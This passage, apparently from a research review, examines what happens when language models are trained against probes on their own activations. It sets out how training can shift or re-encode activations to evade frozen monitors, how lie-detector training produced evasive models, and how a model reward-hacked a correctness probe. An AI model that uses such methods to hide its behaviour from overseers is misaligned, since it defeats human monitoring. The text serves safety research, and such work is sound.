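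There are also cases in between. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, compared the smallest change that flips a linear classifier's decision when the direction is random and when it is the best possible one. In *d* dimensions, the random change has to be about √*d* times as long. If one can choose the best change within a random subspace of *m* dimensions, the factor falls to about √(*d*/*m*). For a 20% drift in 4,096 dimensions, this gives:

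| Where the drift can aim | Change in score, as a share of the activation's norm |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one random direction) | 0.3% |
| Within 41 random dimensions (1% of the space) | 2% |
| Within 410 random dimensions (10%) | 6% |
| Anywhere | 20% |

Even slight control over the direction of a change makes a large difference to a single readout. Gradients determine which directions training uses, so training isn't confined to a random subspace.

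Ordinary drift isn't random in this sense. Shire and Kim found a cosine similarity of 0.041 between the drift from safety training and their probe's direction, which is about 2.6 times the typical random value. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found more structure in the drift from continued training. A single linear map plus a constant, fitted to paired old and new activations, restored the probes in all nine cases. Rotation alone recovered about half of the drift, and full recovery needed a further change of rank 16 to 64. If each activation had moved in its own random direction, no fixed map could have undone the movement.

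Training can target a single readout's direction exactly. The gradient of the score *w*·*h* with respect to *h* is *w*, so if developers add the score to the loss and backpropagate through it, this term's gradient at the readout layer points along *w*. The earlier weights then change to move activations along that direction, as far as they can.

### The parallel with adversarial examples

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses the same arithmetic to explain adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. It considers a linear score with *n* input values and weights *w*. If every value changes by ε, with the same sign as its weight, the score changes by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of an entry of *w*. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel, leaving about ε*m*√*n* when the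 entries are of similar size. For 4,096 values, the ratio between the two is again 64.

They tested this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They also point out that adding random noise during training is a very inefficient defence, because the noise's expected dot product with any fixed vector is zero. Similarly, a probe that still works after many ordinary updates has hardly been tested against a change aimed along *w*, because most of those updates moved activations in directions unrelated to *w*.

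Researchers dispute whether linearity explains adversarial examples in deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are unusually non-linear along adversarial directions. That objection doesn't apply to a linear readout, because its score is exactly linear in the activation. A more important difference between adversarial attacks and training is that an attacker can alter one input at a time, while training has to alter weights that all inputs share.

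### Re-encoding with unchanged outputs

A model can change its activations and adjust its later weights so that its outputs stay the same. *SliceGPT* (2024) uses this property to compress language models. For a rotation *Q* of the residual stream, the recipe has three steps:

1. Multiply the token embeddings by *Q*.
2. Replace every matrix *W* that writes to the stream with *QW*.
3. Replace every matrix *W* that reads from the stream with *WQ*ᵀ.

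Many transformers rescale the stream with RMSNorm before each layer reads it. Rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so each reading matrix, now *WQ*ᵀ, receives *Q* times its old input and gives the same output as before, because *WQ*ᵀ*Q* = *W*. A frozen readout now returns *w*·*Qh*, which can be almost anything, but one refitted to *Qw* returns the old scores. According to *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026), the recipe fails in models that normalise each layer's output before adding it to the stream, and with LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average, it works only for certain rotations.

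*ARO* (2026) notes that an exact rotation of this kind requires the embeddings, all the layers and the output head to share the same rotation.

But a much smaller change is enough to evade a readout. Suppose a probe reads the residual stream after layer 10. Layer 10 could add −*cw* to every activation, and layer 11 could add *cw* back. Only layer 11 would have to adapt to the shifted input. If the probe's direction *w* has length 1, every score falls by *c* while the final output stays the same. In the worked example above, a shift of 8% of the activation's norm would lower the scores of harmful prompts to where harmless prompts scored before. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports a shift of this general kind when training used frozen probes.

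Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how the weights of a network with two linear layers, *y* = *W*₂*W*₁*x*, can change without changing its output. Replacing *W*₁ with *QW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*Q*⁻¹ leaves the output the same for any invertible *Q*. When they let the weights drift among solutions with the same output, a linear decoder fitted at the start quickly became inaccurate. They also trained a non-linear network to recognise handwritten digits, then rearranged its hidden activations on 1,024 images to form a picture of two elephants. This changed none of the network's predicted labels on the training set.

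This freedom shrinks if the weights must be as small as possible or the output as robust as possible to noise in the weights. In the linear network, either condition fixes how similar any two inputs' activations are, but still allows the activations to rotate as a whole. Either would therefore help a readout based on similarities more than it would help a frozen *w*.

### What a KL penalty does and does not constrain

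Because a KL penalty depends only on output probabilities, it doesn't oppose a re-encoding that leaves them unchanged.

Keeping a model's outputs the same does protect some of the information in its activations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the final activations, from which a model computes its token probabilities. If two models give identical probabilities on every input, and their activations and output vectors span the whole space, then one model's final activations are an invertible linear transformation of the other's. A linear readout trained on one model can then fail completely when applied unchanged to the other, but a refitted linear readout can recover the same scores.

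That guarantee no longer holds when the probabilities are close but not equal. Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of models with an arbitrarily small KL divergence whose final activations are far from any linear map of each other. Both models put nearly all their probability on the same token but differ in how the other tokens are arranged around it. Since the other tokens have almost no probability, rearranging them hardly affects the KL divergence.

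Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, proved a guarantee based on logits instead. If two models' logits are close enough on average, their final activations must be close to a linear map of each other. KL divergence limits the logit distance only weakly:

(logit distance)² ≤ (4(log τ)²/τ) × KL divergence

Here τ is the smallest probability that either model gives to any token. If τ is one in a billion, the bound multiplies the KL divergence by about 1.7 trillion, so the bound is useless in practice. In the paper's experiments on image data, networks trained to match a teacher's outputs by KL divergence could lose concepts that a linear probe could read in the teacher. Networks trained to match the teacher's logits preserved these concepts better.

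These theorems show that such pairs of models exist, but they don't show that fine-tuning one would produce the other. They also cover only the last layer, while most monitors read earlier layers.

The effect of the penalty also depends on how training uses the readout's score. If the score is a differentiable term in the loss, its gradient directly favours re-encodings that lower the score, and the KL penalty doesn't oppose them. In standard reinforcement learning, the score only determines which answers to reinforce. The update follows the gradient of log π(*y*|*x*), which has no component along any weight change that leaves all output probabilities the same. The reward therefore doesn't directly push the model towards an exact re-encoding, though it can still favour answers worded so that they score lower.

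A KL penalty can make it harder to remove an unwanted behaviour. If it covers text that shows the behaviour, it penalises changes to the behaviour but not changes that only hide it from the readout. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* avoids this problem by applying the penalty only to ordinary, benign instructions.

### Why the damage may be smaller

Shared weights make a targeted change harder than the geometry suggests. Changing a layer so that harmful prompts score lower also changes its output on other inputs and disturbs any later component that reads along *w*. A uniform shift is relatively easy because the same correction works on every input. If the loss only pushes all scores down, a uniform shift is enough, and it preserves the probe's AUC. But if the loss also requires harmless prompts to keep their old scores, the model has to bring the two classes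 closer together along *w*, which is harder without side effects.

Gradient descent from a pretrained model also tends to make small changes, as the kernel view predicts. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this with an artificial grammar in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*. They pretrained small transformers on text with six interchangeable rules for expanding each symbol, then fine-tuned them on text that used only three. The models quickly stopped using the other three rules, but their internal representations of those rules stayed nearly intact for orders of magnitude more steps. In a model pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone, French output fell sharply well before 100 steps, while the representations deteriorated only after about 100.

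Luo and colleagues propose that the average gradient steadily changed behaviour but did not act on the old representations, which changed only through accumulated noise. After *t* steps at learning rate η, a steady gradient moves the weights by an amount proportional to η*t*, while noise moves them by an amount proportional to η√*t*. Runs at three learning rates matched both predictions. A penalty on distance from the pretrained weights could preserve the old representations without slowing the change in behaviour.

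This is reassuring for readouts in ordinary fine-tuning, but the explanation holds only if training doesn't steadily push the representation in one direction. Including the readout's score in the loss would create such a push. Over 10,000 steps, a steady push moves the weights about 100 times as far as random steps of the same size.

Changing the behaviour may still be the easier way to lower the readout's score. If later layers use the readout's direction to produce the behaviour, weakening the signal along that direction both lowers the score and changes the behaviour. To keep the behaviour, training would have to make the model encode the same information along another direction and adjust later layers to use it.

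How much this helps depends on the angle between *w* and the direction that later layers use. If their cosine similarity is 0.5, the part of *w* perpendicular to that direction has 87% of *w*'s length. Training can then lower the score substantially without changing the signal that drives the behaviour. If the task reward depends on the unwanted behaviour, changing that behaviour would also reduce the reward.

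### Predictions for readouts and behaviour

The considerations lead to different predictions, depending on which one dominates:

| Dominant factor | Frozen readout | Refitted readout | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary drift, no pressure on the readout | Mostly keeps its ranking; the threshold may be off | Works | Changes as the training data dictate |
| Aimed shift, with later layers compensating | Score falls although the concept is still present | Works | Stays the same |
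| Side effects of shared weights | Scores fall more slowly, or for all inputs together | Works | Unrelated abilities may suffer |
| Preference for small changes | Survives only if no small shift can cross the threshold | Works | Changes little beyond what training pushes on |
| KL penalty on outputs | No protection | Likely to work, but without a guarantee | Stays close to the reference on the text covered |
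| Concept drives the behaviour | Score falls, and correctly so | Works | Changes as intended |

Refitted readouts do well throughout the table, but they can also fail. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* describes an objective that trained activations to resemble a reconstruction of them. This removed information that probes could read before, and even freshly trained probes lost accuracy, although the model still predicted text equally well. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) studied image models trained on one task after another. For all but one training method, a linear map back to the old activations restored most, but not all, of the probes' accuracy.

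A high AUC for the refitted readout doesn't show whether the model's behaviour has changed or only its activations, because a model that no longer gives harmful answers can still represent the difference between harmful and harmless text. The refitted readout's scores on the model's own new answers are more informative, because they should stay high if the model still gives harmful answers and fall if it has stopped. Developers can check this by reading the answers.

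## Experiments that train a model on its own readout

To train a model to stop doing something that a readout detects, a developer can add the readout's score to the loss and backpropagate through the activations. Alternatively, the developer can use the score only as a reward or a preference label, so that no gradient passes through the readout. The developer can also have a frozen copy of the original model read each answer, and compute the score from the copy's activations. Changes in the trained model's activations can then affect the score only by changing the answer.

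Frozen readouts seem to fail most easily when gradients pass through them, although a newly trained probe can usually still detect the concept. The model's behaviour may also change, depending partly on whether anything else in the training rewards it.

### Hiding demographic attributes

Researchers were training networks against classifiers of their own activations well before chat models existed. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a small recurrent network to encode tweets for simple tasks, such as predicting whether a tweet mentions another user. They wanted the encoding *h* to reveal nothing about the author's race, gender or age. They therefore trained a second classifier, the adversary, to predict the attribute from *h*, and trained the encoder to do its task while making the adversary fail:

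encoder loss = task loss − λ × adversary's loss

The adversary kept learning throughout, so it was an updated readout. The data were balanced, so random guessing would score 50%. When the task was sentiment and the attribute was race (inferred from the tweet's wording and the author's location), the adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%. But a new classifier with the same architecture, trained on the finished encoder's output for the same tweets, reached 56.0%. The figure was 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training.

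The other attributes gave similar results. The table shows how accurately a fresh classifier could recover each attribute.

| Task | Attribute | After ordinary training | After training against the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The training removed some of the information, but much less than the adversary's accuracy suggested. The adversary probably did worse than the fresh classifier because it was trained on an encoder that changed at every step, while the fresh classifier was trained on a fixed one. Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, heavier penalties and several adversaries at once, which helped somewhat but never removed all of the information.

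They wanted to remove the information, so for them this result was a failure. Someone who wants to keep monitoring a model would find it mildly encouraging, though a monitor with 56% accuracy on a two-way choice is of little use. The encoder could make the adversary fail only by changing how it encoded the tweets, whereas a language model can also change what it writes.

### A toxicity penalty in supervised fine-tuning

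Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, added a frozen probe to ordinary supervised fine-tuning. They trained Gemma-3-1B, in a version without alignment training, on 10,000 toxic comments from online discussions, with the loss

loss = next-token loss + λ × *p*(*h*)

Here *p*(*h*) is the probability of toxicity that the probe assigns to the average activation at layer 20. The aim was to let a model learn from unfiltered text without becoming more toxic.

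The penalty made little difference. Before fine-tuning, 22% of the model's answers to toxic comments were toxic. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 38%, and fine-tuning with the penalty raised it to 35%. The test used 100 prompts, so the difference between the two methods is three answers. In a separate comparison, which cycled through ten probes, raising λ from 1 to 1,000 lowered the rate only from 37% to 34%.

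The probe's AUC was slightly lower after training with the penalty (0.942) than after training without it (0.974). Probes refitted after training reached 0.973, so the model still encoded toxicity in a form that a linear probe could detect. Wehner and Fritz suspect that training mostly lowered all the scores together without changing their order. If so, resetting the threshold would restore much of the accuracy.

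The loss may explain why behaviour barely improved. Its first term trained the model to write toxic comments, and its second penalised activations that looked toxic. The model could minimise both only by writing toxic comments with activations that did not look toxic.

### Frozen and updated probes

A team from Zurich and Tübingen removed that conflict in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, where probes were the only signal about harm. At each step, the current model answers 8 harmful and 8 harmless prompts, and the probes score every token of the answers. The loss is

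loss = average over tokens of Σₖ max(0, 1 + *z*ₖ(*h*)) + β × KL

where *z*ₖ(*h*) is the score from probe *k*, and a positive score means harmful. A token stops contributing once every probe gives it −1 or less. The KL term covers only benign instructions.

The probes score an answer the model has already written, so the gradient passes through the activations but not through the choice of words. The loss therefore never directly makes a safer answer more probable. The answers change only if the altered activations affect later layers, much as they do in steering.

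The team compared two detectors at layer 19, a single linear probe and a set of 16 non-linear probes that flags a token if any one of them does. In the frozen condition, the detector never changed. In the updated condition, the team trained it further after every update to the model, for 2,000 steps with the single probe and 500 with the set. This training used the same 1,500 labelled answers, passed through the current model.

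Neither model reliably refused harmful requests initially. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 has no moderation mechanism, and the team had removed the refusal direction from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Harmfulness in the table is the StrongREJECT score for direct requests on 40 held-out prompts. The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how useful an answer would be to someone with harmful intentions. Ability is the average score on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. The last column gives the AUC of a new linear probe at its best layer.

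| Model | Detector | Harmfulness | Ability | AUC of new probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | No training | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Mistral | Frozen linear probe | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Mistral | Updated linear probe | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| Mistral | Frozen set of 16 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| Mistral | Updated set of 16 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| Llama | No training | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Llama | Frozen linear probe | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
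| Llama | Updated linear probe | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Llama | Frozen set of 16 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Llama | Updated set of 16 | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.87 |

With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero, but the models kept giving harmful answers. Updating the probes made harmful answers much rarer. For comparison, DPO on 750 answer pairs from the same source dataset reduced harmfulness to 0.15 in Mistral and 0.52 in Llama.

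The exact numbers are uncertain. Llama with the updated linear probe first scored 0.22, then 0.35 when the team scored the same trained models again on the same 40 prompts for another experiment. The difference between frozen and updated probes is large enough to remain despite this variation. The ability scores are less informative than they look because the team picked the least harmful checkpoint among those that had kept at least 95% of the original ability.

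#### Why updating matters

The frozen linear probe failed in Llama because the activations of harmful and harmless answers shifted together against the probe's direction, until the harmful ones crossed to the safe side of the threshold. The geometry of aimed changes predicts this kind of uniform shift. The two classes were still easy to separate. Once the scores were low enough, the probe loss was zero and caused no further changes.

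Updating the probe moves the threshold back between the two classes, so a uniform shift lowers the loss only until the next refit. The loss then pushes the model's answers along whichever direction currently separates harmful text from harmless text. The probe continues to detect harmful answers if the model keeps writing them. Discarding the probe and fitting a new one from scratch after every step worked about as well, which suggests that refitting to the current activations matters more than the refitting method.

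The updated linear probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees during training, but the feature itself may have moved much less. When Wehner and Fritz fitted ten toxicity probes to the same unchanged model, using different examples for each, the probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.25, or an angle of about 76 degrees.

#### Answering a different question

At the selected checkpoints with updated probes, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the trained models' responses to harmful prompts. The models often reinterpreted the request instead. For example, the Llama model responded to a request for a bomb-making tutorial by explaining that a "bomb" is a very tasty dish and giving a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers looked compliant but contained nothing usable. A large share, particularly from Mistral, were disrupted text such as endless repetition.

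This follows from what the probes measured. The team fitted them on the tokens of finished answers, labelled harmful or benign, so the training signal depended on the text the model was writing. A recipe scores as benign, and gibberish can too. The loss did not specifically reward recognising a harmful request and declining it. The harmfulness score doesn't distinguish a refusal from a broken answer either, because both are equally useless to an attacker.

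The model seems to have learned to avoid producing harmful text, which is narrower than understanding why it shouldn't help. It still represents the dangerous topic. When the team ran a new probe over a recipe of this kind, the average score was low, but the word "bomb" scored highest. Such an answer might be flagged by a monitor for harmful topics but should not be by one for harmful content.

Two further tests show how the new behaviour differs from ordinary refusal. Removing refusal directions from the models trained with updated probes changed their harmfulness by between −0.03 and +0.07, while the same procedure raised the original Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.09 to 0.76. This would be expected if the trained models hardly use those directions. But fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations easily undid the new behaviour. It raised the harmfulness of Llama trained with the updated set of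 16 from 0.09 to 0.83, and that of the original Llama Instruct only from 0.11 to 0.12. The probe-trained model therefore probably kept most of its old ability to give harmful answers, and the training added a fairly fragile change. The team suggests, but did not test, that further fine-tuning overrides the small LoRA update.

#### Honesty

The same method made Qwen3-14B more honest. The team fitted probes at 16 layers on examples in which a model lies because it was told to. They then measured the share of the model's answers under pressure that didn't contradict what it said when asked neutrally. That share rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with updated linear probes, 0.70 with the sets of non-linear probes, and 0.75 with sets of linear ones.

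Here the answers stayed coherent. For example, when a user asked for an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the model objected to the false premise. The true gains may be somewhat smaller than these figures, because the team used the same 100 test prompts to choose the best of up to 30 checkpoints.

New probes still detected instructed lies with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before training. They were much worse at detecting the kind of dishonesty that the pressure test measures, even in the original model. Their AUC on that test was 0.73 in the original model and 0.69 to 0.72 in the trained ones, so training reduced detection only slightly.

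### Probe scores as preference labels

Wehner and Fritz also tried a method in which no gradient passes through the probe. Gemma-3-1B generated five answers to each toxic comment, and the probe scored them. They then trained the model with DPO, using the lowest-scoring answer as the preferred one and the highest-scoring answer as the rejected one. For comparison, they labelled pairs with a separate classifier that takes only the text as input.

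The held-out probes in the table are frozen probes fitted to the original model but not used for labelling. Before training, 23% of answers were toxic.

| Source of labels | Toxic answers after DPO | AUC of held-out probes | AUC of refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

DPO with probe labels reduced toxicity much more than the penalty did in supervised fine-tuning, and the probes kept working. The probe used to produce the labels still had an AUC of 0.977. Surprisingly, the probes did worst when no probe was used in training.

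Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO encourages the model to preserve the features that distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones. It is hard to see how, because the DPO loss contains only the probabilities of answers, and the model never receives the probe's score. A simpler explanation may be that they used the same text classifier to label the training answers and to decide which answers counted as toxic when they tested the probes. Training on its labels would remove the answers it scores as most toxic and leave borderline ones, which would be harder for any probe to classify.

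The results come from a single seed, and the paper describes them as noisy. They also don't show whether the model stopped representing toxic replies or kept representing them while writing something milder. The comparison does show that "training against a probe" covers very different situations. The supervised run rewarded toxic text and penalised its activations, while DPO only made some of the model's own answers more probable than others.

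Preference training with a lie detector can also produce models that evade the detector. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) let the detector influence the preference labels, in a setting designed to leave an incentive for undetected lies. With GRPO, which lets a model explore its own answers, some of the trained models evaded the detector and were deceptive more than 85% of the time. With DPO, the deception rate stayed below 25% at realistic detector accuracy. GRPO also produced honest models when the detector caught enough lies or the KL penalty was strong enough.

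The KL penalty helped here because the reference model was honest, so penalizing departures from its outputs also penalized dishonest answers. A KL penalty still can't protect a readout from a re-encoding that leaves outputs unchanged.

### A correctness probe as the only reward

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a student project for a Stanford course on reinforcement learning, shows how a very accurate probe can fail as a reward. The project used Qwen2.5-0.5B and a game in which the model must combine three or four given numbers to reach a target. A program can check every answer exactly. After ordinary reinforcement learning on the game, a linear probe at the end of the model's reasoning predicted, with an AUC of about 0.98, whether the answer would be correct.

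The probe was useful for choosing between finished answers. Taking the answer with the highest score out of 16 raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. They then continued training with the probe's score as the only reward:

| Training step | Average probe score | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 |

The score rose for about 30 steps without much harm. Then accuracy collapsed while the score approached its maximum. A second run, started from an earlier version of the model, ended with a score of 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.17.

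Yeung and Ramaswamy traced the second failure to writing style. They had fitted the probe to answers from the model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. In those answers, phrases such as "step by step" correlated with correctness, and the probe had apparently learned this association. At least three such stock features appeared in 15% of that model's answers, but in every answer after the second run. The correlation between the number of these features and correctness was 0.32 in that model and 0.03 after the second run.

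The probe read the activations of a copy of the model, reloaded from the latest checkpoint every round, and its score entered training only as a reward. They loosely describe the model as having gradient access to the probe, but training had no direct way to push activations along the probe's direction. Training still raised the score by making high-scoring text more common.

They also report that the direction began to control the model's behaviour. Before the first run, adding the probe's direction to the activations had no more effect than adding a random one. Afterwards, at one steering strength, it raised accuracy by 8.3 percentage points more than a random direction did. This is weak evidence because, with about 97 prompts, the difference has a standard error of nearly 6 points, and at twice the strength the probe's direction did 5.2 points worse than a random one.

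Keeping the exact check in the reward prevented the collapse. Multiplying the probe's score by the program's verdict limited a wrong answer to at most a tenth of the maximum reward. The first answer was then correct 61.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% after training on the verdict alone, but the difference isn't statistically reliable. A developer with an exact check has less need for a probe, but without that check, the probe's rise to 0.99 would have looked like success.

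### Rewards read from a frozen copy

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to reduce hallucinations, meaning false claims that a model presents as fact. All of them work at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, so they have a commercial interest in the method working. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to correct itself in four steps:

1. The model writes a long factual answer, and two probes find the individual claims and flag those that are probably false.
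2. The model sees each flagged claim again and chooses whether to maintain, retract or correct it.
3. A frozen copy of the original model reads the reply. A probe on the copy's activations estimates whether the reply has dealt with the error properly.
4. Reinforcement learning makes highly rated replies more probable.

Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the examples used to fit the probes, using web search to check claims. Scoring the first 300 training steps with the probes cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 with Gemini.

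Since the probe reads the frozen copy's activations, the trained model can't raise its score by encoding its text differently. It could still learn to write text that misleads the probe, as the student project's model did. To guard against this, Prasad and colleagues multiplied the probe's score by two others, one for whether the reply was legible and one for whether it was on topic.

The headline result is a 58% fall in hallucinations, which includes the effect of running the probes while the model answers users and choosing the best of 32 replies to each flagged claim. It has three parts:

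| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model hallucinates less without any help | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into an answer make the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
| Corrections resolve the flagged errors themselves | 13 |

Only the first part measures how much training changed the model's ordinary answers. Even without this training, the model achieved a reduction of roughly 31% with the same monitoring and inserted corrections. The 10-point improvement seems real, because the trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6) and so hadn't just become vaguer. However, the same Gemini pipeline labelled the probes' training examples and graded the results, so the probes and the evaluation could share some errors. The team checked many of the labels by hand to reduce this risk.

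Prasad and colleagues also ran the reward probes on the trained model's own activations. The probes picked successful replies about as often as they did with the frozen copy, so the training had not noticeably damaged them. This is expected if the reward never depended on those activations, and frozen probes also keep their ranking after ordinary updates. The test covered only ranking, not whether a fixed threshold still works. At a fixed threshold, the separate monitoring probes caught only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations when corrections were inserted into the text.

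One plausible reason a probe reward worked here but failed badly in the number game is that the desired behaviour was easier. A model can nearly always retract a claim it is unsure of, whereas a model with half a billion parameters can't easily get better at arithmetic puzzles but can easily produce stock phrases. The legibility and relevance scores may also have blocked some easy tricks. The two experiments differ in model, task, probe and reward, so they can't show which difference mattered. Prasad and colleagues accept that evasion might appear with more optimisation.

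### Should developers train on internals at all?

Researchers can also deliberately train a model to keep a behaviour while a readout for that behaviour stops detecting it. Partly for this reason, some people think developers should never use readouts in training. Wehner and Fritz cite the name that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz popularised for such training, "The Most Forbidden Technique".

The best argument against training on a readout is that it should be held out, like a test set. Developers already train on a model's outputs, so good outputs are weak evidence that the model is safe. A readout not used in training can provide an independent check. After developers train on it, a low score may mean either that the problem is gone or that the readout no longer detects it. Developers who train on outputs can still inspect the written reasoning behind them, and those who train on that reasoning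 can still inspect activations, but if they also train on activations, they have nothing further to inspect.

Critics also worry that a method that appears to stop reward hacking would be so commercially valuable that companies might adopt it unless someone had already proved that it hides the problem. They think companies should have to show that the method doesn't hide the problem before adopting it.

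Defenders of this research reply that all post-training optimises an imperfect measure of good behaviour. Rewarding answers that people like can teach a model to deceive them, yet few people would forbid training on outputs. Defenders see it as an empirical question whether activations are a worse target. Activations may also carry information that outputs don't, such as whether a model behaved well only because it had recognised a test. If developers can't specify that difference in terms of outputs, they can train on it only by using the model's internals.

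They also point out that a model's internals can be read in many ways, and that training on one probe needn't ruin a different kind of readout or a probe for another concept. Gradient descent tends to find whatever solution is easiest to reach, so a readout only has to be harder to evade than the behaviour is to change.

The experiments support parts of both positions. In the harmlessness study, frozen probes gave a perfect score to a model that still helped with harmful requests, which is the failure critics fear. But new probes worked on the same models, so monitoring was still possible. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* takes its results as evidence against a blanket ban on training against probes.

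Frozen probes left the concept readable but barely changed behaviour. Updated probes did change behaviour, but repeated refitting can also reward making the concept harder to read, since a model could satisfy every future probe by making harmful and harmless text indistinguishable. For this reason, even some supporters of research on internals worry more about updated probes. In the study, the AUC of a new probe changed by no more than 0.04 under any regime, but each run lasted at most 50 steps with 16 answers per step. When the team fitted a new probe from scratch after every step, harmfulness did become harder to read in some of the later layers. The experiments don't show what would happen over the far longer training that frontier developers would use.

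A held-out readout is useful only if it doesn't fail together with the one used in training. In the supervised toxicity experiment, the training probe ended with an AUC of 0.942 and the held-out probes with 0.947, so the held-out probes gave almost no extra protection. They came from the same layer and the same kind of data as the training probe. A probe at another layer, or a different kind of readout, might be more independent, but these studies hardly tested that.

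The dispute matters most for behaviour that nobody can check in any other way. In each of these experiments, researchers had a separate measure of success, such as a toxicity classifier, a judge of harmful content or a program that checks arithmetic, which they used to find out when a probe had stopped tracking the behaviour. For hidden deception, the readout might be the best measure available. Training on internals is most attractive in that case, because output-based training would miss the problem, but developers would also be least likely to notice if training on internals had failed.
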